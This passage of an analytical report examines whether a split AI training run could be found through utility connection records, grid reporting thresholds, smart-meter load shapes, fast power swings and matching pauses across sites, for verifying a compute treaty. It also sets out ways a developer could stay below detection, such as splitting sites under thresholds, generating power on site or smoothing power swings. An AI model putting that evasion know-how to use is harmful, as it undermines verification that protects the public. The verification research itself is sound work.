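Chips and their servers break down during a run. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in the 54 days of Llama 3.1 training, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours, according to Rahman. At that rate, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would have about 1,400 failures whether it lasted 100 days or two years, because it would use the same number of chip-hours.

The longer run would have those failures spread over far fewer chips. There would be one failure for every 21 chips over 100 days, and one for every three chips over two years. A site with 40 chips would have a failure about every seven weeks, and somebody would have to repair or replace the broken parts or let the site slow down. The failure rate comes from less than two months of operation, so it may be too low for equipment in its second year of constant use.

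Sevilla and colleagues give failures as one reason to keep runs short. They cite an earlier Meta project in which breakdowns kept interrupting training on 128 servers after a day or two. Failures are a weaker reason to keep a split run short when it uses a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets the other sites continue when one breaks down.

Hardware also becomes outdated during a long run. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, new chips at the end of a two-year run would do the same work with a little over half the power of the original ones. A developer could replace the old chips partway through, but under a treaty, those extra purchases might be easier to trace than the electricity use.

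## What grid operators and utilities are told about a site

A utility has to connect and bill any site that doesn't generate its own electricity, so there is some record of even a 25 kW site before training starts. The size of the load mostly determines what the record contains and who besides the utility sees it. A customer who wants 100 MW has to give technical data to both the utility and the regional grid operator, often over a year or more, while one who wants 25 kW may only have to open an account.

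### From the application to the first bill

A new customer applying for service to an ordinary commercial building in the United States typically tells the local utility the address, the voltage, the size of the main electrical panel, the expected load and the kind of business. The utility uses most of these answers to size its equipment. It has little reason to check the kind of business, because an engineer can plan a 100 kW connection without knowing whether it will supply servers or freezers.

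The engineer checks the transformer that lowers the voltage for the building, and then the feeder, a medium-voltage line that runs from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. The existing equipment is often enough for the smaller sites. A common service for a small commercial building provides 400 amperes at 208 volts on three phases, or about 144 kilovolt-amperes (√3 × 208 × 400). American practice lets a constant load use 80% of that, about 115 kW. When a new tenant takes over a building with such a service, the utility may learn only a name, a billing address and a start date.

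A 1 MW site needs about 1,200 amperes at 480 volts and normally has its own transformer. The utility's engineers have to check whether the feeder can carry the extra load, and a crew has to install the equipment on site. At 12.47 kilovolts (kV), a common feeder voltage in North America, a 10 MW site would need about 460 amperes, more than many feeders can carry in total. The utility would probably build a dedicated line or connect the site at a higher voltage, so its planners would know about the customer long before the site opened.

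Very large loads also need a transmission study, in which the grid operator's planners model the regional network with the new load included. The planners often hear about the site through the local utility. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* describes a process in which an "eligible customer" requests transmission service on behalf of the large load. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. A verifier with access to applications for these studies would have early warning of a large site. Small sites get no transmission study of their own, and planners see them only as part of the expected load growth at a substation.

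Once a site is running, its meter records the energy it uses and usually its highest demand in each billing period, since commercial customers commonly pay for both. Many meters also store a reading every 15 minutes or every hour. The utility therefore has an accurate measurement of the load at every site size considered here, including 25 kW. Identifying the load as AI training is much harder, because the utility has only the customer's description of the business, the size of the load and its pattern over time.

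Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring as effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly effective at 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective at 100, even if utilities cooperate and nobody is hiding the site. They give the last rating because a site drawing 100 kW is one among millions of mid-size commercial customers. The meter works as well at 100 kW as at 100 MW, but a 100 kW reading rules out far fewer customers.

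### What reaches the transmission operator

A transmission operator's reading at a substation is usually the sum of several feeders, so the operator can't pick out individual customers from it. The computer models operators use to plan and run the network usually treat all the small customers at a substation as one load, which is enough for keeping the grid stable.

Texas is a partial exception because ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, uses 15-minute readings from individual meters to settle accounts between electricity companies. Its files therefore include a small site's consumption, along with that of millions of other customers, but control room operators don't work from those files.

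Operators do notice data centers when many of them disconnect at once. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Virginia caused data centers to drop about 1,500 MW of load at 60 points and 25 substations, an average of 60 MW per substation, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). Texas has had more than 25 incidents in which the grid lost between 100 and 450 MW of large computing loads. In the largest recent case, on July 22, 2026, data centers on the network of the Virginia utility Dominion cut their demand by roughly 3.8 GW after a fault, Meier told an ERCOT working group in *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026).

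A split training run would have to be very large to cause an event like these. If all 100 sites in the 45 MW example stopped at once, the total loss would be less than half that of the smallest Texas incident, and it would be spread across up to 100 substations, at about 450 kW per site.

### Rules for large computing loads in the United States

Sudden losses of load are the main reason American regulators are writing rules for data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert listing immediate actions for grid companies to take in modeling, studying and recording computing loads (NERC, 2026). FERC then ordered NERC to file the first standards by the end of the year, along with criteria for which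 sites must register (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026).

NERC changed those criteria between drafts, as *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) shows. The April draft covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more, if at least 1 MW of the load was computing. The August draft raised the minimums to 50 MW and 100 kV, and covered only sites that primarily contain computing equipment. A factory with a 1 MW computer room could have needed to register under the April draft but would not under the August one, which matters to a verifier who worries about computers inside converted industrial plants.

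The 50 MW version passed its final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposals are not yet binding, as Brinckman expected FERC to approve them in the first quarter of 2027.

The standards would give planners and operators much more information about a registered site than a utility normally has about a customer. In the August drafts that Meier summarizes, the owner must report what share of the site is computing equipment and what the equipment is for, or how it is likely to behave, and must update this information at least every 13 months. Operators can specify what data they need for real-time monitoring, and whoever owns the site's main transformer must install instruments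 that record faults and disturbances on each of its three phases.

The statement of expected use is the most valuable item for a verifier because it bears directly on what kind of computing a site does. Registration alone doesn't show this, since NERC's definition of a computing site includes AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers. An owner could give a false answer, though the recorded behavior of the load would provide some check.

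A second federal proceeding deals with how large customers connect to the grid. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider reforms, with a proposed threshold of 20 MW. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, by ordering six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules. The orders do not themselves change any operator's terms of service, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The orders' working definition of a large load starts at a peak of 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV, according to the National Law Review, and operators may propose their own definitions. Some commenters had wanted a threshold as high as 250 MW. McGuireWoods, a law firm, notes that FERC left the original proceeding open, so a national rule is still possible.

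MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, proposed a similar threshold. It would classify loads above 50 MW as large, and as computational if they include at least 25 MW of demand from computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

Texas already has a legal threshold of 75 MW, set by Senate Bill 6, which has been in force since June 2025. As Brinckman notes, the law doesn't distinguish between data centers and other industrial customers. To weed out speculative applications, it also requires large customers to disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw the first one. This disclosure is unusual in that it connects one company's sites with one another, which a verifier looking for a split training run has to do. It doesn't apply to sites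 below 75 MW.

### Lower thresholds in Europe

European reporting rules cover much smaller sites because they are meant to save energy. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report annually on their operations, including their energy use. Operators can keep trade secrets out of the published information. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which could be a serious gap for a treaty verifier, who may suspect a government's own facilities. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, also passed in 2023, set a lower threshold of 300 kW of rated connection power, not counting redundant supply.

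The table compares these thresholds with sites of 10 MW, 1 MW, 100 kW and 25 kW. Most of the rules refer to peak or installed power, so the conversion uses installed capacity, including cooling, of 2.1 kW for an H100 and about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent for a GB200 rack. The EU rule counts only the computing equipment, so the figures for it are about 1.5 and 0.8 kW.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Site sizes covered |
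|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force since June 2025 | 75 MW | 36,000–70,000 | None |
| NERC registration | Submitted to FERC | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more | 24,000–46,000 | None |
| FERC orders to grid operators | Working definition | 50 MW, connected above 69 kV | 24,000–46,000 | None |
| MISO large-load rules | Proposal | Above 50 MW | 24,000–46,000 | None |
| Energy Department request | Proceeding still open | 20 MW | 9,500–19,000 | None |
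| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Adopted in 2023 | 500 kW of computing equipment | 320–630 | 10 MW and 1 MW |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | Passed in 2023 | 300 kW of rated connection power | 140–280 | 10 MW and 1 MW |

The largest of the four sites falls below every American threshold. Even the 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s, kept in one building, would fall below the Texas threshold, because its 29,000 chips need about 61 MW of capacity. It would exceed the 50 MW thresholds, but splitting it equally between two sites would put only about 30 MW at each. On GB200 racks, the same run needs 32 MW and would fall below 50 MW even at a single site.

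The European thresholds cover many more sites, though not the smallest. If the developer split the H100 run among 100 sites, each would have about 450 kW of computing equipment, slightly below the EU threshold and above the German one. Even the German threshold is about nine times the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft treaty.

NERC's definition covers buildings "at a single location", so, unlike the MIRI draft, it would apply the threshold separately to each site in a split run. Grid companies have no reason to add up the power use of distant sites, because they care about how much power flows through each part of the network, not which computers share a calculation.

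### A reporting line is not a detection limit

These thresholds don't set the smallest site that somebody could detect. A utility builds the connection to a 49 MW data center and reads its meter, so it knows about the site whether or not the owner has to register it with NERC. An operator willing to break a treaty might also fail to report a 600 kW site in the EU. That would be an offense, but someone would still have to find the site from the meter, the building or another source.

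NERC chose its registration threshold according to how much load it would cover. According to the figures in Brinckman, US data centers will have a total load of about 79.5 GW by the end of 2027. Sites that meet the 50 MW and 100 kV criteria account for 86% of that load, while a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. This is good for grid stability, because registering a fairly small number of sites would cover most of the risk. A verifier looking for a hidden training run would be more concerned with the remaining 14%, or about 11 GW. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's entire 10 GW design, and the data probably omit many small server rooms.

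Reporting rules can still help a verifier narrow the search. If every legitimate data center above 300 kW is on a register, the verifier can set those sites aside, at least at first, and concentrate on large constant loads that nobody has declared. This works only if the verifier can compare the register with utility records. In the United States, no national register of this kind would cover the 1 MW site, even after FERC approves the NERC proposal.

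### How a site changes the load on a feeder

Anyone who can get a site's meter records can use them to detect it. A transmission operator, or an outsider with a measuring device on a line, has only totals to work from, which leaves open how small a site they could notice.

A feeder that serves 4,000 homes has an average load of 4.8 MW at the 1.2 kW per household used earlier. A line with a limit of 400 amperes at 12.47 kV can carry about 8.6 MW, which is enough for the homes' evening peak but not for a 10 MW site.

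Suppose the load falls 30% below its average at night and rises 30% above it in the evening, a daily swing of 2.9 MW. Suppose also that the daily average still varies by 5%, or 240 kW, after an analyst corrects for temperature and season. Both percentages are illustrative assumptions, and a real feeder could be steadier or more erratic.

In a single day's readings, a 100 kW site would disappear in the swing. But a site that trains constantly adds the same amount every day, so the analyst can average over time. If σ is the day-to-day variation and the analyst compares *n* days before the site started with *n* days after, the standard error of the difference is

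σ × √(2/*n*) = 240 kW × √(2/30) = 62 kW

for a comparison of 30 days with 30 days. An analyst who wants few false alarms might ignore any rise smaller than three standard errors, or about 190 kW. If the variation is random and follows a normal distribution, roughly one feeder in 740 would exceed that limit by chance.

| New constant load | Share of the feeder's average load | Size in standard errors | Above the 190 kW limit? |
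|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 21% | 16 | Yes |
| 450 kW (the 45 MW run at 100 sites) | 9% | 7 | Yes |
| 100 kW | 2% | 1.6 | No |
| 25 kW | 0.5% | 0.4 | No |

The calculation is optimistic in treating the errors on different days as independent, since a hot week or a holiday affects several days in a row. If 30 days contain only as much independent information as 10, the limit rises to about 320 kW. A longer comparison reduces the effect of random variation, but it also leaves more time for other changes on the feeder.

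Those changes are the larger problem. A new supermarket or a group of vehicle chargers can add 100 kW or more, and utilities sometimes switch whole neighborhoods from one feeder to another for repairs. The analyst would correctly detect each as a change in load but would still have to find the cause. A site already running when the measurements began would produce no rise.

The smallest rise the analyst could notice is larger at the substation than on a single feeder. If four similar feeders share a substation and their loads rise and fall together with the weather, the day-to-day variation is four times as large, which raises the smallest noticeable rise to about 740 kW. If the feeders vary independently, it only doubles, to about 370 kW. On these assumptions, a transmission operator that searched its records could notice a new 1 MW site but would be unlikely to notice a 100 kW one. Operators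 have no routine reason to look, since ordinary growth in demand causes changes of the same size.

The method also becomes less useful as the number of sites increases. A developer who used 450 sites of 100 kW would add 45 MW to the regional total, but with one site per feeder, each site would stay below the limit. Adding up all the feeders in the region would not reveal the extra load, because weather and economic activity would change regional demand by much more than 45 MW. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use to look for exaggeration. Such comparisons can test claims about a national economy, but a split run of this size is far too small for them to detect.

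### Sites that generate their own power

The electric utility may have no record of the load at a site with its own generator. Wasil and colleagues list a data center inside a power plant as one arrangement that could defeat energy monitoring. The 50 MW threshold in FERC's June orders doesn't cover co-located sites, where a customer connects at a power plant, because FERC's working definition of a large load excludes them. Co-location is a commercial arrangement as well as a possible means of concealment, and Epoch AI's 10 GW design also puts its sites next to power plants.

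Generating power on site creates other evidence. An engine that turns 35% of its fuel energy into electricity needs about 2.9 MW of fuel to supply 1 MW. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat at the site, from the engine, its exhaust and the computers, so the site gives off almost three times as much heat as one that buys its electricity. A 1 MW site running on diesel would burn about 7,000 liters a day and need a large tanker truck roughly every four days. If the site used pipeline gas, the gas company would meter its energy use instead of the electric utility.

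Generators that run continuously also make noise and pollute the air, and in many places the operator needs an air-quality permit for them. Solar panels avoid the fuel and exhaust, but supplying 1 MW day and night in a sunny location would take roughly 4 MW of panels and large batteries. The panels would cover about 10 hectares, far more than the data center.

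## The shape of the load at the meter

The pattern of power use might help identify a site that is too small to stand out, because most businesses draw much less power at night and on weekends, while a training run continues around the clock.

### Load factor

Load factor is average power draw divided by peak draw over the same period. An analyst can calculate it from a monthly bill that lists both energy and peak demand:

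load factor = energy in kWh / (peak demand in kW × hours in the month)

Suppose a training site uses 71,000 kWh in a 30-day month and peaks at 104 kW. Its load factor is 71,000 / (104 × 720), or 0.95. An office that draws 200 kW for 11 hours every weekday and 50 kW the rest of the time uses about the same energy, but its load factor is only 0.5.

A training site's load factor won't always be so high. Cooling takes more power on hot afternoons, and broken servers stop drawing power until they're repaired. If the site in this example stood idle for the first ten days of the month, its load factor would fall to about 0.63, even though its draw was constant once it started. An analyst with only the monthly bill could therefore miss a site that would be obvious from daily readings.

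A steady load rules out most offices but not the other round-the-clock customers on Koopmanschap and Barten's list. It also doesn't always distinguish training from other computing. Servers that answer questions from users in one region should be busier when those users are awake, so a strong daily cycle would be evidence against training. But a server processing a long queue of stored jobs can be as steady as a training run.

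### What each kind of meter records

Smart meters usually report every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM* (2026), a paper on detecting electricity theft. The table shows what an analyst could learn about a training site from these readings and other records.

| Recording interval | What the record shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Total energy; load factor, if the bill includes peak demand | Daily and weekly cycles, short stoppages |
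| 15 minutes | Daily and weekly cycles, start date, stoppages of several minutes | Individual training steps |
| Half a second or less | Training steps that take about a second | Detail within each step |
| Microseconds, at a chip's supply cable | The phases of each step | Activity on other chips |

### Searching smart-meter records

Governments and utilities have used electricity data to look for hidden computers, mostly cryptocurrency mines. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes EnergyTool, a system that the Russian telecom company MTS has run since 2021. EnergyTool applies a statistical model to smart-meter readings. MTS says it has detected several hundred illegal mining farms since the start of 2024, and recorded 15% more farms in 2025 than in 2024. Neither MTS nor ComNews, a news outlet that reported on the system, says which features of the load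 the model uses.

EnergyTool is good evidence that a utility can find small computing sites in practice, but the figures don't include the farms it missed or the customers it wrongly flagged. Russian miners also had a reason to use residential accounts, where electricity was cheaper. A large constant load is unusual in an apartment but would attract less attention on a commercial account, which a training site would probably have.

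Some analytics detect changes in a customer's power use. *EnThM*, for example, compares readings with the customer's running average. This could reveal a warehouse whose owner installs servers halfway through the year, but a site that has trained models since it opened has no earlier pattern to compare with.

China tried a similar search when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Its planning agency ordered officials to analyze abnormal electricity use and visit large data centers. In Jiangsu province, officials identified 4,502 internet addresses used for mining, with an average draw of about 2.4 kW each. They found these from network traffic to mining pools rather than meter data, and a private training run has no public pool to connect to. Mining continued despite both kinds of search. Researchers at Cambridge put China's share of Bitcoin computing at 22.3% in September 2021, after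 their data had shown almost none in August.

### Inferring the equipment inside a building

Load disaggregation means inferring which equipment is running from characteristic changes in a building's combined power trace. For example, if a refrigerator compressor adds 2 kW for ten minutes every half hour, software can recognize the repeated step and subtract it from the total.

*Enhancing Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring with Features Extracted by Independent Component Analysis* (2025) lists measurement noise, the types of appliance and how many run at once among the factors that affect accuracy. The paper deals with households. A commercial building usually has many more devices running at once, so accuracy measured in a house is a poor guide to accuracy in a supermarket or hospital.

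Training servers are hard to identify by disaggregation because they rarely switch on or off. In a 15-minute trace, 50 kW of servers looks the same as 50 kW of other always-on equipment. Disaggregation could still help indirectly. If an analyst can account for a supermarket's compressors, lights and fans, and 50 kW remains at every hour of the day, an inspector can ask the owner what is using it.

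### Fast power swings during training

The power draw of a training cluster varies widely over a few seconds. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, using data from racks of H100s. In each training step, all the chips compute at close to their rated power, then pause to combine their corrections, and many of them fall close to idle power. Because the chips pause at the same time, the drops add up across the cluster. The cycle can take less than a second or tens of seconds, and most of the variation in the recorded trace was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second (hertz, Hz).

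The size of the swing is proportional to the number of chips in the job. If each chip has a rated power of 700 watts and drops by a fraction *d*, a site with *n* chips has a swing of

*n* × *d* × 700 watts

Estimates of *d* vary. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for training racks, puts the drop at 80% for an H100. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a drop of about 30%. The table applies both figures to the four site sizes, assuming 1.5 kW of site power per H100. Its last column compares the larger swing with the 4.8 MW average load of a feeder that serves 4,000 homes.

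| Site power | H100s | Swing at 30% | Swing at 80% | Share of feeder load at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,700 | 1.4 MW | 3.8 MW | Too large for this feeder |
| 1 MW | 670 | 140 kW | 380 kW | 8% |
| 100 kW | 67 | 14 kW | 38 kW | 0.8% |
| About 25 kW | 17 | 3.6 kW | 9.5 kW | 0.2% |

In this calculation, the swing is the same share of a site's power whatever the site's size, so a fast meter that measures only that site could record it. On a shared feeder, the swing gets harder to pick out as the site shrinks. The figures for the smallest site may be too high. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the training cycle changed its power by only about 0.4%. The swing at a site with 17 chips is probably between that and the swing at a large cluster.

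An ordinary smart meter can't record these swings. Averaging over a time τ reduces a cycle of frequency *f* to at most 1/(π*f*τ) of its original size. For a one-second cycle and a 15-minute average, that is 1/2,800, so the 38 kW swing becomes at most 13 watts.

Transmission operators have faster instruments and have detected data centers with them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a yearlong record from the Virginia utility Dominion that contained an oscillation of about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first took it for a stability problem and later traced it to the cycle of a computing workload. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz.

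Such oscillations don't always come from training. Dominion also recorded one at nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner confirmed that backup power equipment caused it. The location of the instruments matters too. After the July 2024 fault in Virginia, instruments at the substation recorded the loss of load but not what each data center had done, according to Powerside (2026), a company that sells power monitors. Only 29 of the 70 affected data centers had the company's monitors on their own feeders.

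Utilities have little reason to install fast monitors at small sites. Southern Company, a large American utility, limits a facility's power oscillations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Even the 10 MW site in the table, with a swing of 3.8 MW, would be well within that limit.

Splitting a run across sites that train mostly alone also makes the combined swing smaller. The 10²⁶ FLOP run on 29,000 H100s would have a swing of about 16 MW at a single site if each chip's power dropped by 80%. With 100 sites, each would have a swing of about 160 kW, and there is no reason for their steps to line up. Independent swings add in proportion to the square root of the number of sites, so the total would typically be about 1.6 MW. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, by contrast, the sites train in step, so their swings would coincide.

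A steady reading doesn't rule out training, because data center operators now smooth out training's power swings to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues tested software that gives idle chips extra calculations, and simulated a setting on Nvidia's GB200 that prevents a chip's power from falling below 90% of its rating. The setting increased energy use by 10.5%. They also recommend batteries in the racks, which waste less energy. Meta's engineers used similar software on a very large training cluster, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely.

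### Harmonic distortion near data centers

Computers can also affect the quality of their neighbors' electricity. Grid voltage should follow a smooth wave, which repeats 60 times a second in the United States. Equipment that draws current unevenly adds smaller waves, called harmonics, at multiples of that frequency. Total harmonic distortion (THD) compares their combined size with that of the main wave:

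THD = √(*V*₂² + *V*₃² + *V*₄² + …) / *V*₁

Here *V*₁ is the voltage of the main wave, and the other terms are the voltages of its harmonics. Distortion above 8% can shorten the life of household appliances, according to Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies*.

In 2024, Bloomberg analyzed readings from about a million home sensors made by Whisker Labs. More than half of the households with the worst power distortion were within 20 miles of significant data center activity, according to DatacenterDynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid*.

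The industry disputes the connection. Grid operators replied that their own measurements showed distortion within industry standards, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. CleanTechnica reports that utilities also said data centers have their own substations and transformers to keep them from affecting other customers. Uptime Institute's *Are data centers to blame for power quality issues* (2025) points out that correlation doesn't prove causation, and that many data centers measure and correct their own power quality.

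The Bloomberg result would be of little use for finding a small site even if data centers were the only cause. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 1,260 square miles, enough for a large city and its suburbs. The "more than half" figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all monitored homes are within 20 miles of a data center. Since data centers tend to cluster near cities, that share could be large.

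### Telling training from other computing

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether power measurements can distinguish training from other work. Kimpson and colleagues studied the case most relevant to a utility, a single meter on the supply to a whole facility. Their method looks for the regular cycle of training steps, which wanders in frequency as chips slow down or speed up. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. Then it searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

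*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − λ Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

*N* is the number of frames, and *k*ⱼ is the path's frequency in frame *j*. *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to a typical one. The second sum penalizes sudden jumps, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A training run scores high because it produces one strong, slowly moving frequency, which random variation does not.

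In the simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a main training run. This required a meter that took at least two readings per second and averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third. A 15-minute smart meter averages over a period 1,800 times as long as the half-second limit.

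The method depends more on training's share of the load behind the meter than on the size of the site. It still found every run when training made up a fifth of the computing load. A 100 kW site on the 4.8 MW feeder would be 2% of the total, far outside the tested range, so the utility would probably need a fast meter at the building. About one in seven deliberately disguised runs went undetected through a full day of monitoring, but the disguise nearly doubled the computation required.

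These results come from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from real facilities to check their model of ordinary AI use. The method also detects any regular cycle, whatever causes it. One A100's power controller produced its own cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, and servers answering large batches of questions could produce one too.

Measurements on individual chips are more reliable but need access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings per second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier separated training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was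 the drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in sensors instead. They took nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at recognizing training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other runs. When they trained the classifier on a consumer chip and tested it on data center chips, its accuracy was often below 50%.

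Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording an H200 doing only the work its operator had declared and having a program flag anything that looked different. Across 23.4 hours of recordings of all kinds, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip, an inspector monitoring 67 chips separately would get about 180 false alarms a day.

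In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying chip activity from measurements such as power was "likely difficult" when a state is trying to evade inspection. The newer experiments justify more optimism, at least for sites where inspectors can install equipment. They do little to help a verifier find an unknown site, because inspectors must locate the building before they can attach a probe to a chip.

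### Matching pauses at different sites

A utility might be able to link the sites of a split run if they stop and start together, even if it couldn't identify any one of them alone. Some low-communication training has pauses long enough for an ordinary smart meter to detect, such as the 7-minute synchronization periods in the INTELLECT-1 run. If a site's power fell by half during one of these pauses, a 15-minute reading that included the whole pause would be 23% lower than usual. Every site in the run would show the dip at the same time.

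Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo weaken this pattern because they don't need such pauses. The sites could still occasionally stop together, for example when a developer finds an error and restarts the whole run.

A rough calculation shows how many matching stoppages an analyst would need to link two sites. Suppose each site stops ten times at irregular moments in 100 days, which contain 9,600 quarter-hours. Two unrelated sites would stop in the same quarter-hour about 0.01 times on average (10 × 10 / 9,600). Two matches are therefore unlikely for any particular pair, but 10,000 candidate sites form about 50 million pairs. By chance, about 2,700 of those pairs would share at least two stoppages, and about nine would share at least three. The chance that even one unrelated pair shared at least four would be about one in 40.

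The calculation assumes that unrelated sites stop independently. Storms and grid faults can stop many sites at once, so an analyst would have to remove those events first. Start dates are weaker evidence, because each site has only one, and a developer may open its sites over several months as chips and electrical connections become available.

Most research on correlated data center loads has examined their effect on the grid. This includes the simulations that Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite, which model loads that vary together in different places. According to one of these studies, researchers can't confirm the load patterns of real facilities without private data from their owners.

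A test of the linking method would need several months of 15-minute readings from sites known to share a run, including some that wait for one another and some that don't. It would also need readings from thousands of unrelated constant loads in the same region, along with logs of weather and grid faults. The analysts should fix their matching rule before they learn which sites belong together, then count the correct and false links. Since a developer could spread sites across several utilities' territories, the test should include records from more than one utility.

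## Ordinary buildings and existing data centers as background

A verifier who finds a steady load of 100 kW needs to know how many lawful facilities look similar. For data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023). *Compute at Scale* estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 facilities worldwide had a power capacity above 100 kW and that 335 to 1,325 had more than 10 MW.

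### Data centers of each size

Pilz and Heim based the first range on the number of sites that big technology companies reported, and checked it against the industry's total power use. For small data centers, they had to use commercial directories. Some of these list only colocation data centers, where customers rent space for their own servers. Scaling up one such directory to the whole industry gave about 5,500 data centers, while another gave about 21,250. The published ranges are 70% confidence intervals. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many small company-owned facilities and many in China.

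The number of data centers above 10 MW has probably passed the earlier figure of 1,325. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by hyperscale companies, the biggest cloud and internet firms, at the end of 2025. A few of these may be smaller than 10 MW, but other companies have large data centers too. The total will keep rising, since *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) reports almost 1,500 large data centers in the worldwide pipeline, nearly half of them in the United States.

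The newer counts give much less information about small data centers. According to Hatfield's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Pew Research Center, 2026), the United States had more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development. Of the existing ones, 89% are within five miles of another data center. These totals don't show how many are large, and they depend on what counts as one data center. Epoch AI, for example, generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as a single data center if they have the same operator, while another list might count each building separately.

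Nobody seems to have a complete list of data centers, even of the large ones. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found no comprehensive open list and used one bought from a data company. That list had 675 entries but gave the power capacity of only 397. National energy estimates don't fill the gap, because they can be made without a list of sites. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates the industry's electricity use mainly from equipment shipments and the typical consumption of each device.

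In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed collecting the missing data through an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, starting in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, which is an estimate of paperwork and not a count of facilities. The survey would also cover clearly separate parts of larger buildings, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, so a server floor in an office tower could count. But the EIA would publish only aggregate results, so a verifier couldn't use them to look up a particular address, and the survey would leave out the 100 kW and 25 kW sites.

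The European Union has a better breakdown by size because of its 500 kW reporting rule. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) estimates that the EU has about 2,199 data centers. Of these, 770 reported in the first round, and 698 of those fall into the size classes in the table.

| Installed computing equipment | Data centers that reported | Share |
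|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 14% |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 20% |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 27% |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 31% |
| Above 10 MW | 55 | 8% |

The figure for the smallest class is certainly too low, since most countries don't require data centers of that size to report. Compliance also varied widely. In Germany 335 of an estimated 456 data centers reported, but in Sweden only 7 of 103 did. No country could give the Commission full information on how many data centers it had.

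These figures can still help estimate how many data centers are above 1 MW, a number Pilz and Heim did not give. Koopmanschap and Barten could only place the worldwide total between roughly 1,325 and 30,000. In the EU reports, data centers above 1 MW outnumber those above 10 MW by 8.3 to 1. If the same ratio held for Pilz and Heim's 335 to 1,325 large data centers, there would have been about 2,800 to 11,000 above 1 MW in 2023. The ratio is probably lower where very large data centers are more common, such as in the United States.

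### Other buildings that draw power day and night

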